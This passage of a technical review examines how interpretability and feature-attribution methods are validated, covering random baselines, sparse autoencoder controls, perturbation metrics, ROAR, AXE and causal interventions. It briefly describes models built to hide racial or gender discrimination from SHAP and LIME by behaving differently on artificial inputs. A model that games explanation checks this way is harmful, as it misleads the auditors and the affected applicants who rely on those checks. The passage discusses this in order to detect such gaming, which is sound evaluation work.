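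In another test, Binder and colleagues blurred parts of each image and checked whether the class score fell most for the parts that the method had scored highly. Guided BackProp clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. The researchers conclude that the randomisation test cannot rank methods and should not be the only criterion for choosing one. Developers can detect pure noise by running a method twice on the same network, but not the noise in gradients, which is the same each time.

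### A ranking that never uses the model

For tabular data, the counterpart of an edge detector is a feature ranking computed from the data and labels alone. The simplest version ranks features by the absolute value of their covariance with the outcome. In the worked examples, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, this covariance is half the difference between the average outcome at +1 and the average outcome at −1.

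In Model B, 3x1 + 2x2 + 4x1x2 + x3, these averages for x1 are 3 and −3, so its covariance is 3. The interaction term 4x1x2 averages out, as it does in the tree's first split. The covariances for x2 and x3 are 2 and 1.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, covariance with the output | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model A, SHAP score | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B, covariance with the output | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B, SHAP score | 3 | 2 | 1 |
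| Model C, covariance with the output | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model C, SHAP score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A method that ignores interactions therefore matches SHAP perfectly on Models A and B. It also matches the tree, because for features like these the gain at the root is exactly the square of the covariance (9, 4 and 1), so a greedy tree always splits first on the feature ranked first by covariance.

If the true labels equal the model's outputs plus unrelated noise, each feature has the same covariance with the labels as with the outputs, and anyone can compute it without the model. Developers who compare a new method with SHAP should therefore also report how well a ranking computed from the data alone matches SHAP. Suppose the new method's ranking correlates with SHAP's at 0.85. If the data-only ranking reaches 0.83, the new method's match with SHAP gives almost no reason to think that the method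 describes the model, since a ranking made without the model does nearly as well. If the data-only ranking reaches only 0.30, simple associations in the data cannot explain the match.

A large gain could still come either from using the model or from finding patterns in the data that covariance misses. On data generated by Model C, a random forest trained on the labels could find the interaction between x1 and x2 and rank both above x3 without access to the network under study. A fairer comparison would therefore use the best ranking developers can get without that network, much as Pando compares internal methods with a black-box agent.

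A small gain doesn't show that the new method is wrong. For Model A, the covariance ranking is correct, so no method could improve on it. The developers would need another dataset, or a network trained to depend on different columns, to distinguish their method from one that never uses the model.

### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Methods that read a network's internals need similar controls. Inside a language model, each layer represents a word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers, often thousands long. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

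x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with almost all of the z values equal to zero.

The encoder computes the z values, and the decoder stores the directions d. Training rewards a sum that is close to x and uses few directions. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that each one represents a single concept that the language model uses.

To measure how interpretable latents are at scale, researchers have a second language model read the passages where a latent is most active and write a description, such as "words about economic development". A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

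In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on three kinds of random network. The first was Pythia before any training. In the second, they replaced every weight with random numbers of a similar size. In the third, they did the same but kept the embeddings, the list of numbers that first represents each word. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word's embedding, so a word never had the same representation twice.

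The control scored close to chance. The random networks' interpretability scores were much closer to the trained model's, and for the largest Pythia model the two overlapped. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models, which is consistent with Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that such scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer.

A random network still gives each word a consistent representation, so a latent can respond to a single word, which makes it easy to describe. In an untrained network, one latent responded to "trainers" whether the text meant shoes or people. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. This spread increased in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random networks. Only the trained model had many latents that responded to varied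 words and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues stress that sparse autoencoders may well capture learned computation, but that the average score should not be used as evidence of it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model's trained weights and randomizes part of the autoencoder. One version freezes the decoder, so training cannot change its random directions, and another freezes the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table compares these versions on Gemma 2, the same model as in Pando. Explained variance measures how well the sum reproduces the original activity. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering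 others, such as the language people speak there.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of autoencoder. Average interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for full training and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version.

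Korznikov and colleagues say that their random baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but this is mainly true of the soft-frozen version, which is not really random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have up to 36% of its squared length in a learned direction. The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse on both measures, so these measures detect some of what training adds. The claim has stronger support from probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. The frozen decoder scored 0.70 on this test, the same as full training. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will probably match a given concept by chance.

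The team also planted 3,200 known directions in artificial data, some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents are the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues say their findings criticize how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not the method itself.

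### Dead salmon and null tests

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some locations passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. The paper proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and to test it against a null hypothesis, in this case that a network without the learned mechanism would do as well. Researchers run the same method on B randomised copies of the network and compute

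p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on BERT, a language model, told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer. But at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Much of the information the probes read is already in the words, and random layers preserve it.

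A third experiment used probes on a small Pythia model to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance, and the outputs of random layers accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers. The paper focuses on this gain over the random network rather than the raw score. For the same reason, a match with SHAP needs to be compared with a ranking based only on the data.

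A test against fully random networks can let false positives through, contrary to the paper's claim that no "dead salmon" can remain after it. With a threshold of 5%, one in twenty tests on a random network will pass, so a study of many layers needs the correction for multiple comparisons that the salmon study made famous. For twelve layers, the usual correction lowers the threshold to about 0.4%, which requires at least 239 random copies instead of 100.

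The paper also argues that better methods will not make such tests unnecessary, because many of the improvements so far, including random baselines, are themselves statistical controls that researchers introduced one at a time. It adds that judging explanations by their practical usefulness does not remove the need for controls, since a usefulness benchmark without a null can also reward an explanation of nothing. Both arguments are good reasons to report controls. They give less support to the paper's wider proposal, a formal framework for all interpretability claims, which it calls tentative.

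### Wrong methods that pass

A method that passes a randomisation test is sensitive to the model, but it may still be wrong. Suppose developers apply the test to three faulty ways of ranking the features of Model B's network. They randomise the network's weights and leave the data and labels unchanged.

| Faulty method | Ranking after randomisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the true labels | Same | Fails |
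| A new random order each time | Usually different | Usually passes |
| Coefficients of a linear formula fitted to the network's outputs | Usually different | Usually passes |

When the third method fits a linear formula to Model B, the result is exactly Model A. The formula gets the effect of x2 wrong in every row and gets its direction wrong in half of them. The method depends entirely on the network, so changing the weights changes the outputs and therefore the coefficients. It is still wrong, because a linear formula cannot contain an interaction.

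Researchers sometimes infer more from a passed test than it shows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps. Randomising the weights changed the maps considerably, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but maps that highlighted the wrong regions could have changed just as much.

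Redundancy inside a network can also make it hard to choose between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers a network with two equally simple pathways, each sufficient to produce the output. An explanation based on either pathway could beat a random network, and researchers cannot choose between the two by preferring the simpler one. In the paper's example, they can settle the question only by intervening on single components.

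## Tests that change the inputs or the insides of the model

Changing one feature is enough to tell Model A from Model B. With x1 at −1 and x3 fixed, changing x2 from +1 to −1 lowers the output of Model A (3x1 + 2x2 + x3) by 4 and raises the output of Model B, which adds the term 4x1x2, by 4. A feature ranking can't fail this test because it contains no prediction about the change. A method that correctly predicts the change has passed a harder test than matching SHAP's ranking.

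### Scores based on changed inputs

Several standard metrics use this idea. In the table, s is the model's score for the prediction being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class, and R is the set of features the explanation picks out. Removing a feature usually means replacing its value with an average, a blank or a random value.

| Test | What researchers do | Score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
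| Deletion | Remove features one after another, most important first | Average of s over the steps | Lower |
| Insertion | Start from an empty or blurred input and restore features in the same order | Average of s over the steps | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove R | s(x) − s(x without R) | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Remove everything except R | s(x) − s(R alone) | Lower |
| Infidelity | Change the input by an amount I | E[(φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²] | Lower |
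| Prediction gap, important features (PGI) | Add noise to the top features | Average absolute change in s | Higher |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features (PGU) | Add noise to the other features | Average absolute change in s | Lower |

Of these tests, only infidelity uses the sizes of the attributions directly. The term φᵀI multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and sums the results, which gives the predicted fall in the score. The rest of the formula compares this prediction with the actual fall.

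Model B shows how much a test's result depends on which changes are made. Its output for the input (−1, +1, +1) is −4. At this input, the correct slopes for changing one feature at a time are 7, −2 and 1, while the faulty formula from the earlier example has the coefficients 3, 2 and 1. A negative number in the next table means that the output rises.

| Features flipped | Actual fall | Fall predicted from (3, 2, 1) | Fall predicted from (7, −2, 1) |
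|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −14 | −6 | −14 |
| x2 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| x3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 and x2 together | −2 | −2 | −18 |

If researchers flip one feature at a time, the faulty coefficients have an infidelity of (64 + 64 + 0)/3, or about 43, and the correct slopes have an infidelity of 0. If they always flip x1 and x2 together, the faulty coefficients score 0 and the correct slopes score 256. Flipping both features leaves their product unchanged, so the interaction missing from the faulty coefficients doesn't affect their score. Because the score depends on which features are flipped, a paper that reports infidelity also needs to report the set of changes it used.

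Random noise adds a practical problem, since researchers usually estimate the prediction gap by sampling. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, show how to avoid sampling for trees and ensembles of trees by squaring the change instead of taking its absolute value:

PG²(x, S) = E[(f(x′) − f(x))²].

Here x′ is the input after independent noise has changed the features in S. An ensemble's output is the sum of the values of the leaves that the input reaches, one per tree. Squaring this sum produces a term for every pair of leaves, and each term requires the probability that x′ reaches both. An input reaches a leaf only if every feature tested on the way lies in a certain interval, so it reaches both leaves only if every feature lies in the overlap of its two intervals. Because the noise is independent, that probability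 is a product of one probability per feature. For an ensemble with n nodes, the calculation takes time proportional to n². With the same computing time, ordinary sampling had a relative error of about 13% for single trees and 1% for larger ensembles.

Even when PG² is computed exactly, it depends on the size of the noise. Suppose a tree returns 10 if x1 is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and we explain the prediction for x1 = 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes x1 below 0 in about 16% of cases, so PG² is about 16. With a standard deviation of 0.3, this happens in about 0.04% of cases, so PG² is about 0.04. The smaller noise makes x1 seem almost irrelevant, even though it is the only feature the tree uses.

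### Inputs the model never saw

All of these tests run the model on altered inputs, and many of those inputs are unlike anything in the training data. If a classifier's score drops when researchers black out half of a photograph, the missing pixels may have been important, or the network may respond unpredictably to partly blacked-out photographs. Interventional SHAP has the same weakness, which Slack and colleagues exploited to hide discrimination.

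Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, scored seven explanation methods on 50 photographs and added a deliberately useless one called Fake-CAM. Its heatmap marks everything except the top left corner as important, whatever the image. Fake-CAM had the worst deletion score, 24.3 compared with 3.8 for the best method. But it had the best possible result on Average Drop, which masks the unimportant pixels and measures how much the class score falls. With Fake-CAM's heatmap, Average Drop masks almost nothing, so the score doesn't fall.

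Their remedy is to test explanations only very close to the original image, where the total change is roughly that of switching one pixel from white to black. They use the heatmap to predict the network's output for each slightly altered image, then divide the prediction error by the actual change in output. Fake-CAM does badly on this measure. Staying close to the image reduces the problem of unnatural inputs, but it means the test can only show whether a heatmap describes tiny changes correctly. A person looking at a heatmap often wants to know what would happen if a whole object disappeared.

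### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a different remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Run the explanation method on every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the most important pixels with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered images, and repeat the training five times.
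4. Measure how far accuracy falls on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on images with missing pixels, so unfamiliarity with such images no longer explains a fall in accuracy. A large fall is good evidence that the removed pixels carried information about the label. The benchmark's own check on artificial data supports this, since ROAR correctly gave a poor result to a ranking that put uninformative features first.

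After retraining, however, researchers are testing a different model. Suppose the network computes Model A, and the table again has a column x4 that copies x2. A correct method ranks x2 second and x4 last. When researchers remove x2 and retrain, the new network can use x4 and lose no accuracy, which makes the correct ranking look wrong. The benchmark paper acknowledges this ambiguity. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), which used ROAR to compare Kernel SHAP with integrated gradients, adds that a combination of other columns can also replace the missing ones. It points out that ROAR measures which features matter to a model's accuracy rather than to a particular prediction. A ranking computed from the labels alone, without a model, could therefore score well on ROAR.

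ROAR can also give heatmaps misleading scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that attributions with less information about the model can get better scores. In its experiments, simple processing that did not use the model often improved a heatmap's score, apparently because ROAR favours blurry maps. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes a problem with negative attributions. If a method gives negative scores to pixels on the object, ROAR removes those pixels last, and the new network can still recognise the object from them. Accuracy then stays high, so the method scores poorly even if it also found the pixels that mattered most.

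Whether a test retrains the model or perturbs its inputs can change which method scores better. Gajewski and colleagues built a ranking that repeatedly adds whichever feature most raises the squared prediction gap (PG²), a perturbation measure, and compared it with SHAP on three tabular datasets. For the larger ensembles, the two rankings had the same top feature in only 13% to 57% of rows, depending on the data and the noise. The new ranking almost always scored higher on PG², but SHAP did better after retraining. Gajewski and colleagues say the first result isn't very surprising, since the ranking was built from PG².

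### Testing the tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked these scores with the reliability tests that psychologists use for questionnaires. They trained a network to sort small colour images into ten classes, with 86% accuracy, and explained its predictions with SHAP and three other methods, using an edge detector as a control. They scored the heatmaps by deletion, removing either the most or the least important pixels first, and by the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of removing that pixel alone. They computed each score twice, replacing the removed pixels once with the average colour and once with random colours.

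They then asked three things about each score:

- Does it put the explanation methods in the same order for every image?
- If one method's score rises from one image to the next, do the other methods' scores rise too?
- Do different scores agree about the heatmaps of a single method?

Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent the order of the methods was across images. Alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between images and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if the order is the same for every image and 0 if the orders are random. They found that the scores varied widely between images, changed with details such as the replacement colour, and could be statistically unreliable for individual heatmaps. They also concluded that the scores did not measure the same underlying quantity.

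A low alpha could arise without any fault in the test, because SHAP may really describe the network better than gradients on some images and worse on others. The sensitivity to replacement colour is a more serious problem, since papers rarely justify their choice of colour. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which uses similar tests, notes that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. For example, Average Drop reliably gives Fake-CAM excellent scores, but those scores are not valid.

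Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that some of the conflict would remain even with perfect measurement. Their model takes four features, each 1 or 0, and returns 20 when all are 1. Setting just one feature to 0 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three explanations, using each one's top two features to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

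| Scores given to features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion. The explanation in the top row has an infidelity of 0 because it predicts every single-feature change exactly. But features 1 and 2 produce an output of only 1 without the others, so they have the worst sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, and the output is again only 1, so features 3 and 4 have the best comprehensiveness.

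Interactions cause part of this conflict. In a model without interactions, such as Model A, each feature has a separate effect, so the drop in output from removing a set of features and the drop from removing all the others always add up to the same total. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency then rank any two sets in the same order.

Shanklin and colleagues describe eight criteria in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They think the criteria differ because explanations don't come with a statement of what they mean. A list of important features might mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that those features are enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness is a test of the first meaning, and sufficiency is a test of the second. Neither test can replace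 the other, so researchers need to decide what the explanation means and what people will use it for before they choose a score.

This account convincingly explains the four-feature example, where every number is exact. It is less helpful for the differences Tomsett and colleagues found between average and random replacement colours. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle whether the choice of replacement values is part of an explanation's claim or a source of measurement error.

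### The reasons for a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to loans. A US lender that rejects an applicant must state the "principal reasons", and official guidance requires them to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of Shapley's formula. It groups related features into factors and divides the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among those factors. The lender then gives the factors with the largest shares as its reasons.

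The reference profile is easier to choose. Rejected applicants want to know why they were rejected instead of approved, so it is natural to compare them with someone who only just qualified. The guidance gives a similar comparison as one of its examples. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a stronger applicant, who is at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every feature.

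Interactions between inputs are harder to handle. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
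| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, correcting it would help the applicant more than fixing either named factor, but the applicant would have no reason to check it. A notice based on a new method that matched the Shapley ranking perfectly would also leave out credit use.

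Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails in some cases. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing. Both factors would score zero although together they cause the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule, but they ask lenders who use the Shapley ranking to explain why dividing up joint effects should determine which reasons an applicant sees.

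### AXE, a test that uses only real rows

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) want a test that needs neither a known correct explanation nor artificial inputs. They argue that an explanation should depend on the row and on the model, but not on how the model behaves away from real data. They also warn that researchers can define the prediction gap so that it reproduces SHAP or LIME exactly, which guarantees the reproduced method a perfect score.

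Their proposal, AXE, works as follows for each row:

1. Take the n most important features in that row's explanation.
2. Find the k rows in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the row from its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Check whether the prediction is correct.

The AXE score is the share of correct predictions over the dataset. The set of features can differ from row to row, so AXE is not a single surrogate for the whole model.

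Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models like those Slack and colleagues built, whose output depends on race or gender for real rows but on one or two harmless features for the artificial rows that SHAP or LIME generates. In each of the ten combinations of dataset and model, a good test should score an explanation that names race or gender above one that names a harmless feature. AXE did so in all ten, while PGI failed in three and PGU in seven. For one model of German loan data, AXE scored the correct explanation 1.00 and the false one 0.68.

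This is strong evidence that AXE resists such attacks. But the design also suits AXE, because in these models a single feature decides the output and is therefore its best predictor. AXE measures whether features predict the model's output, and a feature can do that without the model using it. In the hospital example from the discussion of surrogate trees, the model ignores the ward. With n = 1, AXE would still score an explanation that names the ward at about 0.90 and one that names a real cause at about 0.64. Changing the ward in one row and running the model again would expose the mistake, because the output would stay the same. The changed row might be unusual, which is why Rawal and colleagues want to avoid this kind of test, but here the test gives the right answer.

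### What interventions on internals test

Changing the inputs can't show how a network computes its output. Every test described so far in this section would give the same result for a program that multiplies a number by two and one that adds the number to itself. To test a claim about internal steps, researchers have to measure or change something inside the network.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that papers in this area often claim more than their methods estimate. They sort the evidence into three levels used in the study of causation, from weakest to strongest. Association means that two things occur together, intervention means that changing one changes the other, and a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case. Most methods supply evidence of the weaker kinds.

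| Method | What researchers would like to claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Its latents are the network's own set of concepts | A few directions at a time reproduce the network's activity well (association) |
| Written description of a latent | The latent represents the concept described | The description predicts when the latent is active (association) |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit produces the behaviour | Removing the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts (intervention) |

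Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activity predicts refusals, researchers can say that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that it produces refusals. If changing that activity changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the activity affects refusals under the tested conditions. They still can't say that they have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack.

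Ablation and activation patching are the two most common interventions. In ablation, researchers switch a component off, usually by setting its activity to zero or to an average, and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy a component's activity from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Gupta and colleagues used patching to train planted circuits into networks, but researchers can use it on any network whose internals they can edit.

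Suppose a network computes Model B by adding the activity of a unit h to the contributions of the network's other parts. Developers claim that h holds the interaction term, 4x1x2. A rival claim is that h holds every term that involves x2, which is 2x2 + 4x1x2. The developers run the network on (−1, +1, +1), where the output is −4. They then either set h to zero or replace its activity with its activity from a run on (−1, −1, +1).

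| Claim about h | Predicted output with h set to 0 | Predicted output with h copied from the other run |
|---|---|---|
| It holds 4x1x2 | 0 | +4 |
| It holds 2x2 + 4x1x2 | −2 | 0 |
| The network doesn't use it | −4 | −4 |

If the developers report only that ablating h changed the output, they have ruled out only the claim in the bottom row. Stating a precise predicted value before the experiment makes a wrong explanation much less likely to pass the test. If the developers had predicted 0, an output of −2 would count against their explanation, but if they see the −2 first, they can easily find a reason why it fits.

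Ablation can miss important components. If a network has two redundant pathways, switching off only one doesn't change the output, so researchers need to switch off both at once to see that the output depends on them.

### When several explanations pass

Researchers can extend the prediction from one swap to a whole algorithm. They write down a candidate algorithm, match each of its variables to part of the network, and change a variable in the algorithm and the matching activity in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such changes after which the two outputs agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes activation patching, sparse autoencoders and many other techniques within this single framework. It argues that claims about neural networks can meet an unusually strict standard of falsification because researchers can precisely measure and alter every part of a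 network, which they cannot do with brains or economies.

Even an explanation that scores perfectly on this test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR. There is more than one natural way to compute XOR, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

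Méloux and colleagues found several answers to each question they asked:

- Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error.
- For a given circuit, several accounts of what its units compute were consistent with their activity.
- For XOR, they tried only two candidate algorithms, and both reached an interchange accuracy of 1.
- The same algorithm could match several different parts of the network equally well.

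The researchers fixed the behaviour to be explained and the type of explanation in advance, so these are rival explanations of the same behaviour, not descriptions of it at different levels of detail. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so few interventions could distinguish between them. A richer task would allow more tests, but a larger network also contains far more candidate circuits, too many to check. The study proves that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but it doesn't show how many explanations would meet those criteria in a large language model.

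Some programs search a network for the part that best fits a given algorithm. If there are enough parts to choose from, a wrong algorithm may fit one of them, so the final score should come from interventions not used in the search.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether uniqueness is necessary. A developer who wants to predict or control a network can reasonably accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Someone who claims to know how the network really works needs stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that support the same explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats causal agreement as necessary but not sufficient, and adds that an all-or-nothing verdict is awkward for explanations that are only partly right.

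Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers report all the explanations they can't distinguish by experiment, instead of presenting one as the mechanism. For the XOR network, they would list both recipes and state that every intervention so far fits either. That is a weaker claim than most papers make, but other researchers could then look for an intervention on which the two recipes predict different outputs.
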